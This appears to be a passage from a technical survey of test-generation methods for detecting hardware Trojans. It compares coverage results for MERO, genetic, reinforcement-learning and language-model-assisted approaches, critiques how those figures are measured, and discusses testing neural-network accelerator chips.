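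Before the search, the program draws a sample of possible triggers with up to four rare nodes. It then scores each vector t by

$$f(t) = R(t) + 10\,I(t)$$

where R(t) is the number of rare values that t produces. I(t) is 1 if t is the first vector to activate a given trigger in the sample, and 1/n if it is the nth. Activating a new trigger is therefore worth as much as ten more rare values, so the search keeps moving towards triggers it hasn't yet activated.

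The solver computes the starting population from a small share of the sampled triggers. After the search, it looks for a vector, or a proof that none exists, for each trigger that no vector has activated, typically 5–10% of the sample.

The final step deals with the payload. If fewer than five vectors activate a trigger, the program first creates variants by changing input bits that the trigger doesn't seem to need. For each trigger, a fault simulator then finds the nodes where an error would reach an output, and the program keeps a small set of vectors that exposes errors at all of them.

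Saha and colleagues measured coverage on newly sampled Trojans with activation probabilities below one in a million. These are the averages for eight benchmark circuits:

| Test set | Trigger coverage | Trojan coverage |
|---|---|---|
| MERO | 50.2% | 35.3% |
| Genetic search | 76.6% | 61.5% |
| Genetic search and solver | 80.4% | 65.2% |
| With the payload step | 79.5% | 66.4% |

Most of the gain over MERO comes from the genetic search, although the figure for that search includes the help of the solver's starting vectors. The payload step adds little coverage but shortens the test sets by 7%, to about the length of MERO's. Generating the tests took 2.7 to 5.5 hours per circuit.

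The solver should resolve nearly every trigger in the original sample, but the vectors activate only about 80% of the new ones. A test set tuned to one sample of triggers therefore only partly covers others. Coverage was lowest for the largest circuit, s38417 (22,179 gates), at 57% for triggers and 38% for Trojans.

The sample also depends on the rareness threshold. On c7552, coverage was highest at θ = 0.09. A higher threshold fills the sample with easy triggers, and a lower one leaves too few triggers to guide the search.

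### Three uses of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly chooses an action that changes a state, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its choices to earn more. Three methods apply this to test generation. Pan and Mishra (2021), in *Automated Test Generation for Hardware Trojan Detection using Reinforcement Learning*, presented TGRL. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *AdaTest*, and Gohil and colleagues, with DETERRENT, followed a year later. They define the problem in very different ways:

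| Method | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGRL | Rare values and SCOAP scores in the circuit under the current vector | Flip each input bit with a learned probability | Number of rare values produced, plus their SCOAP scores |
| AdaTest | All vectors chosen so far | Add a batch of new vectors | Progress on rarely excited nodes, SCOAP scores, and difference from earlier vectors |
| DETERRENT | A set of rare nodes that one vector can excite together | Add another rare node | Square of the new set's size, or 0 if the node conflicts |

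### TGRL: learned bit flips

An n-bit vector has 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations of flips, too many to score one by one. TGRL therefore learns one flip probability for each input bit. Training raises the probability of flips that earned a high reward and lowers it for the others.

Flipping several bits at once avoids MERO's main difficulty. If the learned flip probabilities are 0.9 for x₅ and x₆ and 0.1 for the other four bits, 111100 becomes 111111 with a probability of 0.9⁶, or 53%. But if the starting vector is 110011, the same probabilities would usually turn off both of the bits that node R needs, so a single set of probabilities can't suit every starting vector.

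Chen and colleagues object that TGRL isn't reinforcement learning, because it fits a model by gradient descent rather than making a sequence of decisions. The published algorithm supports this objection. The reward also does not depend on the vectors already in the test set, so a vector that repeats the same rare values gets as much reward as one that produces new ones.

TGRL's reported results are nevertheless good. With test sets as long as MERO's and a threshold of 0.1, its trigger coverage averaged 96.1% on seven ISCAS circuits, compared with 81.6% for TARMAC and 25% for MERO. TGRL took 17 minutes on average to generate tests, including 500 rounds of training, while TARMAC took 1.8 hours. Much of the speedup probably comes from replacing solver calls with simulation. Pan and Mishra did not test the reward without SCOAP scores, or the method with untrained flip probabilities, so we don't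 know how much the reward and the learning each contribute.

They report 8.6% coverage for their MERO baseline on s35932, which looks doubtful because Lyu and Mishra found that both MERO and random vectors activated every sampled trigger in that circuit.

Gohil and colleagues later tested TGRL vectors supplied by Pan and Mishra. On four circuits, the vectors activated 86.5% of four-node triggers on average, compared with 99.3% in the original paper. The supplied sets were shorter than the published ones, which may explain part of the gap. Random sets of the same length activated only 27.75%. On c6288, TGRL's coverage fell steeply as the triggers became wider.

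### AdaTest: choosing vectors in batches

AdaTest starts with vectors from a satisfiability solver. In each round it generates 200 candidates and adds the 80 with the highest reward to the test set. One part of the reward is

$$V_{\text{rare}} = -\sum_r |20 - c_r|$$

where $c_r$ is the number of times rare node r has taken its rare value so far. Each excitation raises this term until the node reaches 20 and lowers it afterwards, which steers the search towards neglected nodes. Another part compares the values of all the circuit's nodes with their values under earlier vectors, and so favours vectors that put the circuit in a new state.

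Chen and colleagues state that AdaTest trains no model. It scores candidates, keeps the best and samples more often from those that did well, much as a genetic algorithm does. Any improvement therefore comes from the reward and the selection rule, not from a learned way of choosing.

On 12 circuits with 50 Trojans each, AdaTest's Trojan coverage averaged 98%, compared with 83% for MERO and 69% for TRIAGE, an earlier genetic method. AdaTest needed 100 to 3,700 vectors and at most about two minutes per circuit.

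Several features of the experiment make these figures look better than they are. The triggers had only three nodes. At the threshold used for most of the circuits, three independent nodes take their rare values together about once in 700 random vectors, so about 2,100 vectors would activate such a trigger with 95% probability. Some of the sampled triggers were much rarer, at around one in ten million, but the comparison doesn't include random vectors as a baseline. MERO also started from only 2,500 random vectors, instead of the 100,000 in the original work, with the target still set at 1,000 excitations per node.

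AdaTest's search also stops as soon as the Trojan activates, so the vector counts measure how soon it finds a Trojan that is present. A tester with a clean chip would have to run the search to its end.

Chen and colleagues sped up the scoring by running the circuit on programmable hardware. For a circuit of 6,473 gates, about 90% of the logic they used went to scoring rather than to the circuit itself. That overhead would be a serious obstacle for a design with millions of gates.

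### DETERRENT: building compatible sets

DETERRENT chooses among rare nodes instead of input bits. In the five-input circuit from the discussion of TARMAC, suppose the program starts with node A. Adding B earns a reward of 4, and then adding C earns 9. If it adds D first, it earns 4 and then nothing more, because neither B nor C is compatible with A and D together. After training, a satisfiability solver computes one vector for each of the largest distinct sets.

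With this reward, a program that has learned to prefer ABC will seldom produce the set AD, which an attacker could also use as a trigger. Starting each run from a random rare node reduces this problem, because some runs will start from D. After training on c2670 settled on too narrow a range of sets, Gohil and colleagues also added a penalty for making the same choices too consistently.

The first version of the method activated only about 70% of the triggers on the MIPS processor after 12 hours of training. Each compatibility check took a few seconds, and training needed millions of steps. Giving the reward only at the end of each run made training 87 times faster, but the largest compatible set shrank from 53 nodes to 50.

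A better solution was to compute in advance which pairs of rare nodes are compatible. During training, the program ignores every node that conflicts with one already in the set. This excludes no useful action, because choosing a conflicting node would have left the set unchanged. With this change and a reward at every step, DETERRENT activated 97% of the triggers on the MIPS processor.

The table of compatible pairs is TARMAC's satisfiability graph, so the main difference between the two methods is how they pick nodes from it. A comparison of them is therefore a fair indication of what learning adds. Gohil and colleagues tested both on 100 four-node triggers per design:

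| Design | Vectors, TARMAC | Coverage, TARMAC | Vectors, DETERRENT | Coverage, DETERRENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c2670 | 5,306 | 100% | 8 | 100% |
| c5315 | 8,066 | 61% | 1,585 | 99% |
| c6288 | 3,205 | 100% | 2,096 | 99% |
| c7552 | 9,357 | 73% | 5,910 | 85% |
| s13207 | 9,659 | 80% | 9,600 | 80% |
| s15850 | 9,512 | 79% | 6,197 | 81% |
| s35932 | 3,083 | 100% | 6 | 100% |
| MIPS processor | 25,000 | 100% | 1,304 | 97% |

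Coverage differs greatly only on c5315, where the 61% figure for TARMAC is doubtful. If Lyu and Mishra's figure of 98.8% is right, learning adds almost nothing to coverage on that circuit.

The main benefit is a shorter test, but the reported average exaggerates it. Gohil and colleagues report an average reduction by a factor of 169 on the seven ISCAS circuits. Nearly all of this comes from c2670 and s35932, and the average for the other five is 2.1. TARMAC's tests could also have been shorter, because Gohil and colleagues set their lengths to match TGRL's. In Lyu and Mishra's experiments, fewer than 100 TARMAC vectors had been enough on c2670.

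Each design needs its own training run, which took up to 12 hours. TARMAC took 6.5 minutes for the MIPS processor on 64 threads. At 100,000 vectors per second, replacing 25,000 vectors with 1,304 saves about a quarter of a second per chip, or 66 hours of tester time over a million chips. A large production run could therefore save more tester time than the training takes.

DETERRENT seems to cope well with a wrong guess about the attacker's threshold. In one experiment, vectors from training at θ = 0.14 activated 99% of triggers built from nodes with θ = 0.1. Its coverage on c6288 also stayed steady as triggers became wider, which suggests that using compatible sets works better for wide triggers than TGRL's bit flips.

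Researchers have also continued to develop methods that don't use learning. Saravanan and colleagues describe LATENT, from 2024, as statistical test generation based on ATPG. LATENT, MERO and every other method they tried missed the Trojans they had hidden inside library cells.

### COVERT: testing a processor without its netlist

The buyer of a finished processor usually has a manual that describes its instructions, but no list of its internal nodes. COVERT, which Hasan and colleagues presented in 2026, fills the gap with an openly published processor that has the same or a similar instruction set. It works as follows:

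1. Simulate ordinary benchmark programs on the open design and record how often each signal takes each value.
2. Trace each rare signal back through the logic towards the part that decodes instructions.
3. Have a language model turn the trace into a described event, such as a misaligned memory access or an arithmetic overflow, and suggest instructions that might cause it.
4. Have the model write a program to cause the event, and simulate the program on the open design. If it fails, return the error or the result to the model for another attempt.
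5. Run the successful programs on the purchased processor.

To decide whether a program worked, COVERT compares the signal's activity with its activity during an empty program. An increase counts as success.

Hasan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model chosen partly for its cost. When the model had only the manual and a brief prompt, its programs caused 24% of the events in the part of the processor that fetches instructions. This rose to 47% after they converted the instruction tables to structured data, set stricter coding rules and fed errors back to the model. Examples of successful programs helped further, but fetch events remained difficult. The model tended to write short loops, whereas events such as cache misses need large programs that jump between distant addresses.

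The open design was Cappuccino, a processor core with the OpenRISC instruction set. Two other open cores stood in for purchased chips. Marocchino has the same instruction set but can execute instructions out of order. PicoRV32 uses RISC-V, so the language model had to translate the programs' assembly code. For events with a rarity of 5% or less, the results were:

| Processor and module | Rare events | Triggered | Share |
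|---|---|---|---|
| Marocchino, instruction fetch | 78 | 62 | 79.5% |
| Marocchino, decoding | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Marocchino, arithmetic | 12 | 11 | 91.7% |
| Marocchino, memory access | 107 | 85 | 79.4% |
| Marocchino, control | 86 | 74 | 86.0% |
| Marocchino, all modules | 304 | 253 | 83.2% |
| PicoRV32 | 101 | 86 | 85.1% |

Hasan and colleagues summarise this as more than 80% trigger coverage for the rarest 5% of events. However, the 5% is a limit on how often a signal is active, not a share of all events, and 39% of Marocchino's events fall below it. Coverage rises when the limit is relaxed, reaching 91.8% for all 182 events on PicoRV32, but the number missed stays at 15. All the misses are therefore among the rarest events, which an attacker is most likely to use.

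The experiment also doesn't report the coverage of ordinary benchmark programs alone, so it's hard to tell how much the purpose-written programs add. For Cappuccino, the researchers left out signals that never changed during the benchmarks, so the benchmarks had already caused every event on the list at least once. The same may be true of many events on the other two processors.

### Combined events

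A single event corresponds to a trigger of width one, so Hasan and colleagues also built triggers from several events on Marocchino. The joint probabilities of these events were as low as 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Coverage ranged from about 60% for instruction fetch to nearly 100% for decoding and arithmetic.

The 60% is close to what random pairing would give. If the programs cause 79.5% of fetch events, they cause both events in about 63% of random pairs. Causing both events at different times is enough to activate a Trojan that stores a record of the first event until the second occurs. A Trojan that needs both in the same clock cycle, or in quick succession, is much harder to activate, and separate programs for the two events may never activate it. Hasan and colleagues suggest putting random code before each program to vary the processor's state, but leave this for future work.

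### Whether rare events carry over

COVERT relies on the assumption that the purchased processor has much the same rare events as the open one. This assumption is reasonable for events that the instruction set defines, such as an overflow or a misaligned access, because any processor that follows the manual must handle them, however it is built. It is less reasonable for events that come from a particular implementation, such as a correction by error-checking memory. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that coverage may drop when the purchased chip has features that the open design lacks.

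Their results give some support to the assumption. Marocchino has 304 rare events and Cappuccino has 154, so at least about half of Marocchino's have no one-to-one counterpart, yet the programs triggered 83% of Marocchino's events. But this could also mean that almost any varied set of programs would trigger many of the events. Hasan and colleagues report that the translated assembly programs added only about 2% to PicoRV32's coverage, which also suggests this second explanation.

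PicoRV32 is also an easy test because it is a very small core without caches or memory management. A commercial processor has many more features that no open design shares, and an attacker who knows the chip can build the trigger from them. Even the open design gives an incomplete list of events. Of Cappuccino's 858 signals, 325 didn't become events because they never changed in the benchmarks or the analysis failed on them. Signals that never change during normal programs are good candidates for a trigger.

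Hasan and colleagues propose generating events from several open designs, which would increase coverage. A buyer still could not directly check that coverage, because the experiments read internal signals in a simulation and a purchased chip shows only its outputs. The buyer would have to compare each program's results with those of a trusted instruction-set simulator, and would notice a Trojan only if it changed the chip's results.

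## What a coverage figure shows

When researchers report that a test set detects 95% of hardware Trojans, they mean 95% of a set of artificial Trojans. They draw the triggers at random from the nodes below a rareness threshold, fix the number of nodes per trigger, and simulate the resulting Trojans in one version of one circuit. The same method's coverage can fall from nearly 100% to nearly zero with a different threshold, number of nodes per trigger, or circuit.

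### How the sample changes the result

This is clearest with random vectors, because their results don't depend on how well someone programmed a test generator. The table gives their trigger coverage in experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues, Gohil and colleagues, and the developers of TARMAC, in that order.

| Circuit | Four nodes, θ = 0.2, 100,000 vectors | Four nodes, θ = 0.1, 3,083 to 9,659 vectors | Eight nodes, θ = 0.1, 100,000 vectors |
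|---|---|---|---|
| c2670 | 92.56% | 10% | 0.3% |
| c5315 | 98.08% | 37% | 1.1% |
| c6288 | 99.91% | 54% | 18.9% |
| c7552 | 91.83% | 10% | 0% |
| s13207 | 88.89% | 3% | 0% |
| s15850 | 48.10% | 3% | 0% |
| s35932 | 100% | 99% | 100% |

Shorter tests explain part of the drop in the middle column. On c7552, 9,357 random vectors activated 10% of the triggers. Extending that test to 100,000 vectors would have raised coverage to 68% at most, well below the 91.83% at the higher threshold. On s35932, the choices hardly matter because random vectors activate almost all the triggers.

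Raising the threshold θ has two opposite effects on coverage. It admits nodes that take their rare values more often, so the average trigger is easier to activate by chance, but it also admits more nodes and therefore many more possible triggers. On c3540 and c7552, MERO's coverage rose steadily with θ and levelled off above 0.2. Gohil and colleagues raised the threshold on c6288 until there were 64 times as many possible triggers, and DETERRENT's coverage fell by no more than 2%. DETERRENT computes compatible groups with a solver and gains little from triggers that are easy to activate by chance, so a high threshold favours MERO in a comparison between the two.

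The margin of error on a coverage figure shrinks as more Trojans are sampled. At 95% coverage, it is about four percentage points with 100 Trojans, 1.4 with 1,000 and 0.14 with 100,000. Gohil and colleagues sampled 100 Trojans per circuit, so the 81% for DETERRENT and 79% for TARMAC on s15850 differ by two Trojans.

The effective sample can be much smaller than the stated one. Chakraborty and colleagues drew 10,000 Trojans for s13207, then discarded those with impossible triggers. Every percentage they report for four-node triggers on this circuit is a multiple of 1/18 (27.78% is 5/18, 83.33% is 15/18, 88.89% is 16/18 and 94.44% is 17/18), so it seems that only 18 Trojans, or a small multiple of 18, remained. If 18 remained, MERO's trigger coverage of 94.44% is consistent with a true value anywhere from 73% to 99.9%, and MERO triggered only one more Trojan than random vectors did. The figures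 for s15850 fit a sample of 79.

### Two figures for MERO

In 2009 Chakraborty and colleagues reported an average Trojan coverage of 82.78% for MERO with four-node triggers. In their 2023 comparison, Jayasena and Mishra reported 29.8%. They used seven of the same eight circuits, on which the 2009 average was 85.3%. These are the settings:

| Setting | Chakraborty and colleagues | Jayasena and Mishra |
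|---|---|---|
| Rareness threshold | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Target excitations per node, N | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Trigger width | 4 | 1 to 6 |
| Scan chains | full scan | none |
| Starting random vectors | 100,000 | not stated |
| Rare nodes in c5315 | 817 | 443 |
| Rare nodes in c6288 | 199 | 479 |
| Rare nodes in c7552 | 1,101 | 517 |

The threshold and N are the same, so they can't explain the gap. The lack of scan chains probably explains much of it on the three circuits with flip-flops, where average coverage fell from 84.7% to 11.7%. Jayasena and Mishra say they left out scan chains to give the earlier methods an advantage, which is puzzling because MERO's developers had assumed full scan. Scan chains make no difference on the four circuits without flip-flops, yet average coverage there still fell from 85.8% to 43.3%.

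Trigger width doesn't explain that either, at least if widths from one to six were equally common. Even if MERO missed every trigger with five or six nodes and did no better on narrower ones, which should be easier to detect, than it had on four-node triggers in 2009, its coverage on the four circuits would still be 57%.

MERO's coverage of 8.2% on s13207, 11.7% on s15850 and 15.2% on s35932 is also surprisingly low. If all trigger widths were equally common, one trigger in six would have a single node, so a test set that detected all the single-node Trojans and no others would reach 16.7%. MERO must have missed some single-node Trojans, either because it never excited the node or because the error never reached an output.

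The experiments also differed in how many rare nodes they found. At the same threshold, c6288 had 199 in one and 479 in the other, probably because the netlists differed or the researchers estimated the probabilities differently. A test of TGRL by Gohil and colleagues shows how much a netlist mismatch can affect coverage. For three circuits they had TGRL's vectors but not the matching netlists, so they applied the vectors to their own versions. Coverage was 5% on s13207, 8% on s15850 and 58% on s35932, compared with 3%, 3% and 99% for random sets of the same length.

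The program may also have performed worse. In the TARMAC experiments, where triggers had eight nodes and a threshold of 0.1, MERO activated 38.2% of them on c2670, 50.6% on c5315 and 76.6% on c6288. Jayasena and Mishra report lower figures for the same circuits (27.6%, 49.3% and 57.2%), although their triggers should have been much easier to activate. Their measure may also require a visible error, which would lower the figures somewhat.

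The paper doesn't give the number of starting vectors MERO had or state whether its running time was limited. In a separate test on ten AES designs, it lists exactly 54,000 seconds (15 hours) for MERO on every design, which looks like a time limit. The original MERO program had needed almost 45 hours for c7552, including the coverage calculation. My guess is that a similar limit on the benchmark circuits could have stopped MERO early. Most of the gap for the circuits without flip-flops has no documented explanation.

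### Attackers who know the test method

A coverage figure equals the chance of detecting an attacker's Trojan only if the attacker picks it at random from the same list that the evaluation sampled from. An attacker who knows the test generation method can look for triggers the method tends to miss, even without seeing the tester's vectors.

Suppose 94% of possible triggers are easy, and every test set that the method generates activates all of them. The other 6% are hard, and each new test set activates a random sixth of them. Average coverage is then 94% + 1% = 95%. The attacker runs the method once on the clean netlist, picks triggers at random and discards any that the resulting vectors activate. One candidate in 20 remains, and all that remain are hard. The tester's fresh test set therefore has only a one-in-six chance of activating the attacker's trigger.

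| How the attacker picks the trigger | Chance that the test activates it |
|---|---|
| At random | 95% |
| At random, discarding those that the attacker's own test set activates | 17% |
| At random, discarding those that the tester's actual vectors activate | 0% |

A sample of 100,000 random triggers would put coverage within 0.14 points of 95% in all three cases. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate for random triggers but no information about how the attacker chooses a trigger.

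The size of the effect depends on how unequal the triggers are. If each one had the same independent 95% chance of activation in every new test set, an attacker would gain nothing by screening them. Measurements of MERO suggest that they are very unequal. Jayasena and Mishra counted how often MERO, with N = 100, activated each of 1,000 rare signals in an elliptic-curve cryptography module. It never activated about 340 of them. An attacker could find these signals by running MERO once, and any trigger that included one of them would escape that test set. About 81% of random four-node triggers would include at least one.

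ND-ATPG activated about 780 of the same 1,000 signals the full 100 times and the rest nearly as often. An attacker trying to evade it would have to look for combinations of signals that it misses.

Attackers can also use signals that aren't on the tester's list. Jayasena and Mishra note that a low rareness threshold speeds up test generation but leaves more rare signals off the list. They discuss Trojans built from a linear feedback shift register, a chain of flip-flops that steps through a pseudo-random sequence. Its bits aren't rare, so the tester has to add them to the list separately. If the circuit's inputs can't control the register, Jayasena and Mishra expect their test vectors to do about as well as random ones.

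Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues (2023) make the related criticism that benchmark Trojans reflect their designers' way of thinking and focus mainly on how often signals change. They instead use reinforcement learning to find good hiding places in a circuit and to generate tests based on several criteria. This should produce more varied Trojans, but the search program also has built-in assumptions about what makes a Trojan hard to find.

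Coverage can also drop to zero when a Trojan violates one of a method's assumptions, as happened with the Trojans that Saravanan and colleagues hid inside library cells.

### Benchmark circuits and industrial netlists

Most ISCAS circuits have thousands of gates, and the largest Trust-Hub designs have tens of thousands. According to Popryho and colleagues, production netlists usually contain tens to hundreds of millions of standard cells. A netlist of ten million gates is about 2,800 times as large as c7552, which has 3,513 gates. If the same share of nodes were rare in both, the larger netlist would have about 66 trillion times as many sets of four rare nodes.

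High coverage on a small circuit is weak evidence of high coverage on a large one. MC-ATPG reached 100% on the ISCAS circuits but only 54.8% on a processor with 497,843 signals, where the triggers came from just the 130 rarest signals.

Methods that examine the netlist without activating the Trojan also have trouble with large designs. A graph-learning detector treats the netlist as a network and learns from examples which connection patterns suggest a Trojan. In 2025 Popryho and colleagues trained three such detectors on Trust-Hub circuits and tested them on seven generated designs with 30,000 to 1.78 million nodes.

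HW2VEC, which passes information between neighbouring nodes, could not process the four largest designs. On the smallest design, it detected rarely active nodes but did not identify the trigger. On a design with 212,000 nodes, it did no better than chance on the rarest 1% of nodes. Netwise and NetVGE, which represent nodes more compactly, could process every design. Netwise became less sensitive on designs of 367,000 nodes or more. NetVGE found parts of the affected logic but not the exact trigger, and its accuracy was between 49% and 70%.

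Popryho and colleagues attribute these failures to the distance between trigger and payload. To link the two, a detector has to follow connections through many gates, which takes too much memory on a large netlist. Splitting the netlist saves memory but can cut the path between trigger and payload. Members of the same group had developed Netwise and NetVGE, so the tools probably didn't perform poorly because the group was unfamiliar with them.

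The accuracy figure is hard to interpret. Trojan nodes typically make up far less than 0.1% of such a design, so if every node counted equally, a detector that flagged nothing would be more than 99.9% accurate. The generated patterns also do not change the circuit's behaviour, and a working payload might be easier or harder to recognise.

The group's 2026 method, *ADVERSARIAL*, did better on large designs. Popryho and colleagues report a mean AUC of 0.84, which is the probability that the method ranks a random Trojan node above a random clean one. Results on the small benchmarks varied widely. An analyst who inspected the top 10% of the ranking would find all the Trojan nodes in c6288 but only 10% of those in s15850, no more than by inspecting nodes at random. In each of six larger designs, with 14,000 to 9.87 million nodes, the analyst would find 90%. The Trust-Hub circuits contain no test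 circuitry, which can resemble a Trojan, so the false-alarm rates measured on them may be lower than those on real designs.

### Evidence from real chips

The coverage figures for MERO, DETERRENT and MC-ATPG all come from simulations. The activation results should largely hold on a working chip, because it should produce the same logic values as its netlist. But a simulation can't show which Trojans attackers build.

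Imaging has more direct evidence. Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, describe the trial in which researchers compared microscope images of four chips with altered layouts and found 37 of 40 changes. Puschner and colleagues give the results for each chip:

| Feature size | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
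| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The four chips have 3.4 million cells in total, while Ruhr University Bochum mentioned "more than 1.5 million" in its announcement. The comparison took another two to five hours per chip. On the 28-nanometre chip, an analyst would have to check 367 flagged cells to find the seven real changes, which is manageable. Dust or debris affected 161 cells across the four chips, so cleaner samples would help.

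These detection rates have the same weakness as trigger coverage. One team made ten changes at random positions on each chip, and another team looked for them. The second team found seven of the ten on the 28-nanometre chip, which is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. An attacker would not choose positions at random, and could use the pairs of look-alike cells that Dorschel and colleagues later identified.

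The trial provides no evidence about logic testing because none of the chips contained a working Trojan to activate. It also depends on the original design being clean, as does logic testing for Trojans inserted by an untrusted foundry.

### Trojans that logic testing can't detect

Logic testing controls digital inputs and checks digital outputs, so it isn't suited to Trojans that have analogue triggers or that leak information through radio signals or power consumption. If a trigger depends on the chip's temperature, for example, there is no combination of logic values for a test generator to target, though a test could still activate the Trojan by accident.

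Full activation doesn't expose a payload that leaves every output value unchanged. For example, a payload can leak a secret by slightly delaying an output whose value stays correct. With scan chains, ND-ATPG reached every rare branch in ten Trust-Hub versions of AES, but a test that compared only the encrypted data would pass all ten because the Trojans don't alter that data.

Samples for measuring coverage normally leave out Trojans that logic testing cannot detect. If these made up a fifth of the attacks a buyer was worried about, a test set that detected 95% of the others would detect only 76% of the total. To find the rest, the buyer would need physical measurements or imaging.

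## Testing chips that run neural networks

A Trojan can attack a neural network through the circuitry of the chip that runs it or through the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Clements and Lao (2018) drew this distinction in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, which they describe as the first study of hardware Trojans in such chips. A Trojan in the weights moves with the network to any chip. Chip tests are meant to find Trojans in the circuitry, which can corrupt a network even when its weights are clean.

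### One array for all the weights

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that replaces a negative total with 0. The result is its activation value, which becomes an input to the next layer.

Accelerators are chips built to do these multiplications and additions quickly. Many of them use a systolic array, a grid of identical cells that each hold one weight. A cell multiplies its weight by the input that arrives from the left, adds the product to a running sum from the cell above and passes the new sum down. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight in row i and column j, and $x_i$ is the input to row i, the bottom of column j delivers

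$$y_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\, x_i$$

The array in Google's first Tensor Processing Unit has 256 rows and 256 columns, so it holds 65,536 weights at a time. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the company's main networks had between 5 million and 100 million weights. The chip loads the weights in array-sized blocks called tiles and runs the inputs through each tile in turn. The smallest network needs about 76 tiles and the largest about 1,526, but both use the same 65,536 multipliers, so a larger network takes longer to run but doesn't add gates for the tester to check.

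*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) contrasts shared arrays with dataflow designs, which give each layer its own processing units. The circuitry of a dataflow design therefore grows with the number of layers.

### What favours the tester

The cells of an array are identical, and the tester can load any weights into them. An 8-bit multiplier has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so the tester can try them all. Every cell can be tested at once by loading the same weight everywhere and streaming in all 256 input values. Loading a tile takes 256 clock cycles on Google's chip. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018) gives the time to run B inputs through an array of N rows and N columns as 2N + B cycles, which is 768 here. Repeating both steps for all 256 weight values takes 262,144 cycles, or less than half a millisecond at 700 MHz. This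 would activate any trigger that depends only on one multiplier's two inputs. It could miss a trigger that also depends on the running sum, which can take millions of values, or one that depends on several cells.

Tests for manufacturing defects already exploit this regularity. *FLARE* (Venkatasubramanian, Wan and Cadambe, 2026) finds a faulty weight register by feeding in numbers that share no factors. Suppose four rows receive 7, 9, 11 and 13, and the column's output is too high by 33. Of these, only 11 divides 33, so the fault is in the third row and adds 3 to the weight stored there. With 16-bit numbers, one such vector identifies the row with probability above 0.98 in arrays of up to 256 × 256 cells, if each column has at most one fault. A second vector resolves the ambiguous cases. Scan chains can also locate a faulty cell, if the chip has them and the tester can access them.

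A defect of this kind affects the output whenever the stored weight disagrees with the faulty bits, so a few vectors are enough to detect it. A Trojan's trigger may need much more specific values. In *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays*, Peltekis, Nicopoulos and Dimitrakopoulos (2025) tested an 8 × 8 array using the network's own weights. They applied four test vectors to each tile and compared the sums with precomputed ones. Over all the tiles of three image-recognition networks, the tests detected about 94% of stuck-at faults. Most of the missed faults were inside the multipliers, where the networks' weights did not exercise them. The researchers argue that a clean result still makes errors very unlikely for the tile in use. That is reasonable for a permanent defect, but a Trojan could be triggered by an input unlike any of the four vectors.

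### The golden reference

A tester who knows a network's weights can compute its correct output in software and compare it with the chip's. If the network uses integer arithmetic, any difference, however small, is suspicious, because the order of additions doesn't affect the result as long as no total exceeds the available range.

Comparing the numbers a chip computes with the expected values helps because a Trojan may barely change how many images the chip classifies correctly. In *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, Chen, Huang and colleagues built Trojans into a small circuit that recognises handwritten digits with 99.64% accuracy. When they activated a Trojan that corrupted one of nine pixel inputs, accuracy fell only to 96.96%. Another Trojan leaked the weights through extra output bits and left the accuracy unchanged.

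Floating-point chips are harder to check because they round intermediate results. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when the chip works from left to right, but 1 when it does the subtraction first. Manufacturers seldom document such details for their matrix units. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) cites experiments in which three successive Nvidia chips kept 24, 25 and 26 bits in their running sums. It warns that software following the usual arithmetic standard may not match the hardware.

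Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) worked out these details for 11 Nvidia chips in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*. They built a software model of each matrix unit, compared it with real chips on ten million random inputs and corrected the model until every bit agreed. So an exact reference is possible for floating-point chips too. But a single sum of sixteen 8-bit products has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs, so ten million matches can't rule out rare disagreements. The model should come from chips that the buyer has other reasons to trust, because correcting it to match a suspect chip could copy a Trojan's behaviour into the reference.

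### Triggers that depend on activation values

Suppose a network takes four neighbouring pixels, a, b, c and d, as input, each with a brightness from 0 to 10. Three of its neurons detect sharp edges by subtracting one pixel's brightness from another's and replacing negative results with 0. A Trojan activates when all three neurons have values of at least 8.

| Pixels a, b, c, d | a − b | c − b | c − d | Trojan |
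|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 0, 0, 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | inactive |
| 0, 0, 9, 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | inactive |
| 9, 9, 9, 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | inactive |
| 9, 0, 9, 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | active |

Developers check accuracy with validation images. If these images never have more than one sharp edge within four pixels, they can produce the first three rows but not the fourth. Each of the three neurons then reaches a high value many times during validation, but all three never do so at once, and adding more images of the same kind doesn't change that.

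Random pixels do much better in this small example. Of the 14,641 possible combinations of four pixels, 31 activate the Trojan, so about 1,400 random images give a 95% chance of activating it. But neurons in later layers usually depend on many pixels, whose random values tend to average out. If a neuron compared the average brightness of two areas of 100 pixels each, a difference of 8 would be about 18 standard deviations from the mean. Random images would practically never produce that difference, but an image with one of the areas bright and the other dark would.

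On a programmable accelerator, the tester can avoid this problem by loading weights that pass each input through unchanged, then feeding in the activation values directly. Each random vector then has a 2⁻²⁴ chance of activating a trigger that needs exact values in three 8-bit signals. At one vector per clock cycle, testing the array in Google's chip would have a 95% chance of activating the trigger in less than a tenth of a second. If the trigger needed eight exact values, reaching the same chance would take about 2,500 years. The method also fails if the trigger depends on the weights of a particular network, because the tester has replaced them, and it can't be used on chips with fixed weights.

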